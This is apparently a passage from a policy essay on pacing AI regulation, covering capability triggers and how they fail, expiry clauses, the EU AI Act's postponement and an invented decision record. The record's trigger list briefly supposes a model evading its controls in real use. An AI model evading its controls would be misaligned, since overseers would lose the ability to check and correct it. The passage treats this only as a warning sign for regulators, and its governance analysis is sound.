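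### Triggers and how they fail

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that puts a policy into effect when a measured quantity reaches a stated level. IFP suggests that triggers could help opposing camps compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own research gives up little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

A trigger must leave time to act. Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete 160-hour tasks, and a new rule takes a year to put into force. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the government must set the trigger at 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, 49 hours is low enough.

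The measurement can also stop working. METR's staff report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

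Companies may also relabel their work to avoid a rule. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest safeguard would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. But that would restrict safety research, so they propose exceptions and accept that the rule will restrict some harmless activities.

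Sometimes nobody wants to declare that a trigger has been met. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. A regulator should therefore declare when a trigger has been met, using evidence that companies must provide.

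Several triggers are safer than one, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose each of three independent indicators has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If any one indicator can trigger the policy, the government detects 99% of real dangers but has a 27% chance of a false alarm. If it requires two of the three, it detects 90% and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%. Indicators that share a weakness will do worse than this.

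### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date makes officials reconsider a measure even if no trigger has been met. It achieves little if they can publish a review and change nothing, so the law should require a minister to renew, amend or end the measure and give reasons.

An expiry clause ends a measure automatically unless lawmakers renew it. It can fail if renewal becomes routine. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful law can also lapse by accident. A 2015 US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, as the government was about to shut down, and Congress took six weeks to restore it temporarily. Companies may also wait for a rule to expire.

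Lawmakers can decide whether a policy should expire by default by asking whether it would be worse for the policy to lapse by accident or to last too long by accident. A ban that would do great harm if it lasted too long should expire unless they renew it. Incident reporting imposes little burden and may give the only warning of a danger, so it should stay in force until they repeal it.

### The EU's postponement

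The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to keep to a schedule. The Act requires providers of AI it classes as high-risk, such as systems used in hiring, lending and policing, to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

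The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, said that the technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without a delay, companies would have faced higher costs and uncertainty about how to comply. The Commission first suggested that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates as the latest possible start. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates alone so that companies could plan.

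Digital rights groups and trade unions objected that the delay would leave people without protection from unfair or faulty systems for longer. The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The delay also exempts more systems, because most of those already on the market when the duties begin don't have to comply unless their makers significantly change the design.

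The Commission's reasons for the delay were practical and did not include a forecast of slower AI progress. The UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow five- to sixteenfold during the 16-month delay, so the standards may be out of date when they arrive. Delaying duties that companies could not meet without standards was reasonable, but the case for delaying duties such as basic record-keeping was weaker. If the standards are ready in 2027, the same argument won't justify a second delay.

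### A one-page decision record

A decision record lets people check later whether the forecast, the costs or only the timetable has changed. In this invented example, a country with a leading AI company is considering a law that would let its regulator make the company wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, January 2027 | Pass the law now. The regulator may use it only after the trigger. |
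| Forecast relied on | Five advisers put the chance that AI will do a leading company's research without human researchers by the end of 2028 at 15%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 60%. Three relied mainly on METR's work. |
| Cost of needless action (C) | Drafting, staff and some lost investment. |
| Cost of acting too late (L) | The company uses models that nobody has had time to check. Four advisers think this 6 to 12 times as bad as C, which gives thresholds of 8% to 14%. |
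| Strongest dissent | Adviser A (15%) thinks L is only twice C, because foreign companies wouldn't have to wait and the law would prevent little harm. A's threshold is 33%, so A opposes the law. |
| Trigger | The regulator confirms two of three findings: AI does 90% of the company's research tasks without human review; progress is three times its historical rate for six months; a model evades its controls in real use. |
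| If a measurement fails | The regulator names a replacement within 30 days. |
| What would change the decision | Repeal the law if progress falls back to its historical rate for a year, or if research moves abroad and the waiting period stops protecting anyone. Lengthen the period if checks regularly find serious faults after day 60. |
| Review and expiry | The minister reviews the law every six months. Each waiting order ends after a year unless the regulator renews it. The law stays in force until parliament repeals it, because an accidental lapse would cost more than an unused law. |
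| Who answers for it | The technology minister signs the record and replies to objections within 30 days. |

Adviser A opposes the law because of how large A thinks L is relative to C, not because A gives the lowest forecast. If A thought L was six times C, the threshold would be 14%, and a 15% forecast would be just high enough for A to support the law. The minister would therefore learn more from finding out whether foreign companies would accept a similar waiting period than from asking the advisers for new timelines.
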